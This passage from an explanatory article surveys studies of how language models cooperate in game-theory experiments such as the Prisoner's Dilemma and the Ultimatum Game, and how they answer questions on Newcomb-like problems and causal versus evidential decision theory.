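- *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested models in a game where cooperating is the dominant strategy, so that there is no dilemma at all. Models without step-by-step reasoning cooperated only about 60% of the time. Models of this kind may therefore play sensibly in a familiar dilemma without having worked out the incentives.

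Training matters as well. Affonso found that the company behind a model predicted its level of cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. Cooperation fell from 50.3% with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with its later small model, GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. In the Ultimatum Game, Anthropic's models offered 40–50% of the money, much as people do, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. All the models faced the same incentives, so these differences must come from the models themselves.

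Telling models to be rational doesn't remove the differences between them. Za and colleagues found that this instruction had opposite effects on different model families. This could happen if some models associate rationality with dominant strategies and others with superrational cooperation.

### What models say about Newcomb-like problems

Researchers can also ask models directly about decision theory. In Newcomb-like problems, an agent's choice is evidence about something it doesn't cause, such as a prediction already made or the choice of a similar player. In 2025, Oesterheld and four colleagues published a collection of questions about such problems. Some questions test whether a model understands the problem, and decision theorists agree on their answers. Others ask what the agent should do, which defenders of CDT and EDT disagree about.

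More capable models tended to give answers more favourable to EDT. Kundu and colleagues say the same trend is described in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a report on the model's abilities and safety.

This trend doesn't show that better reasoning leads to EDT, because the models were trained on arguments for both sides, and more capable ones may reproduce a different part of that debate. A model may also endorse one theory in a discussion and follow another in a game. The trend is compatible with the defection that Tewolde and colleagues observed, because EDT recommends cooperating in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma only to players who have reason to expect their choices to match.
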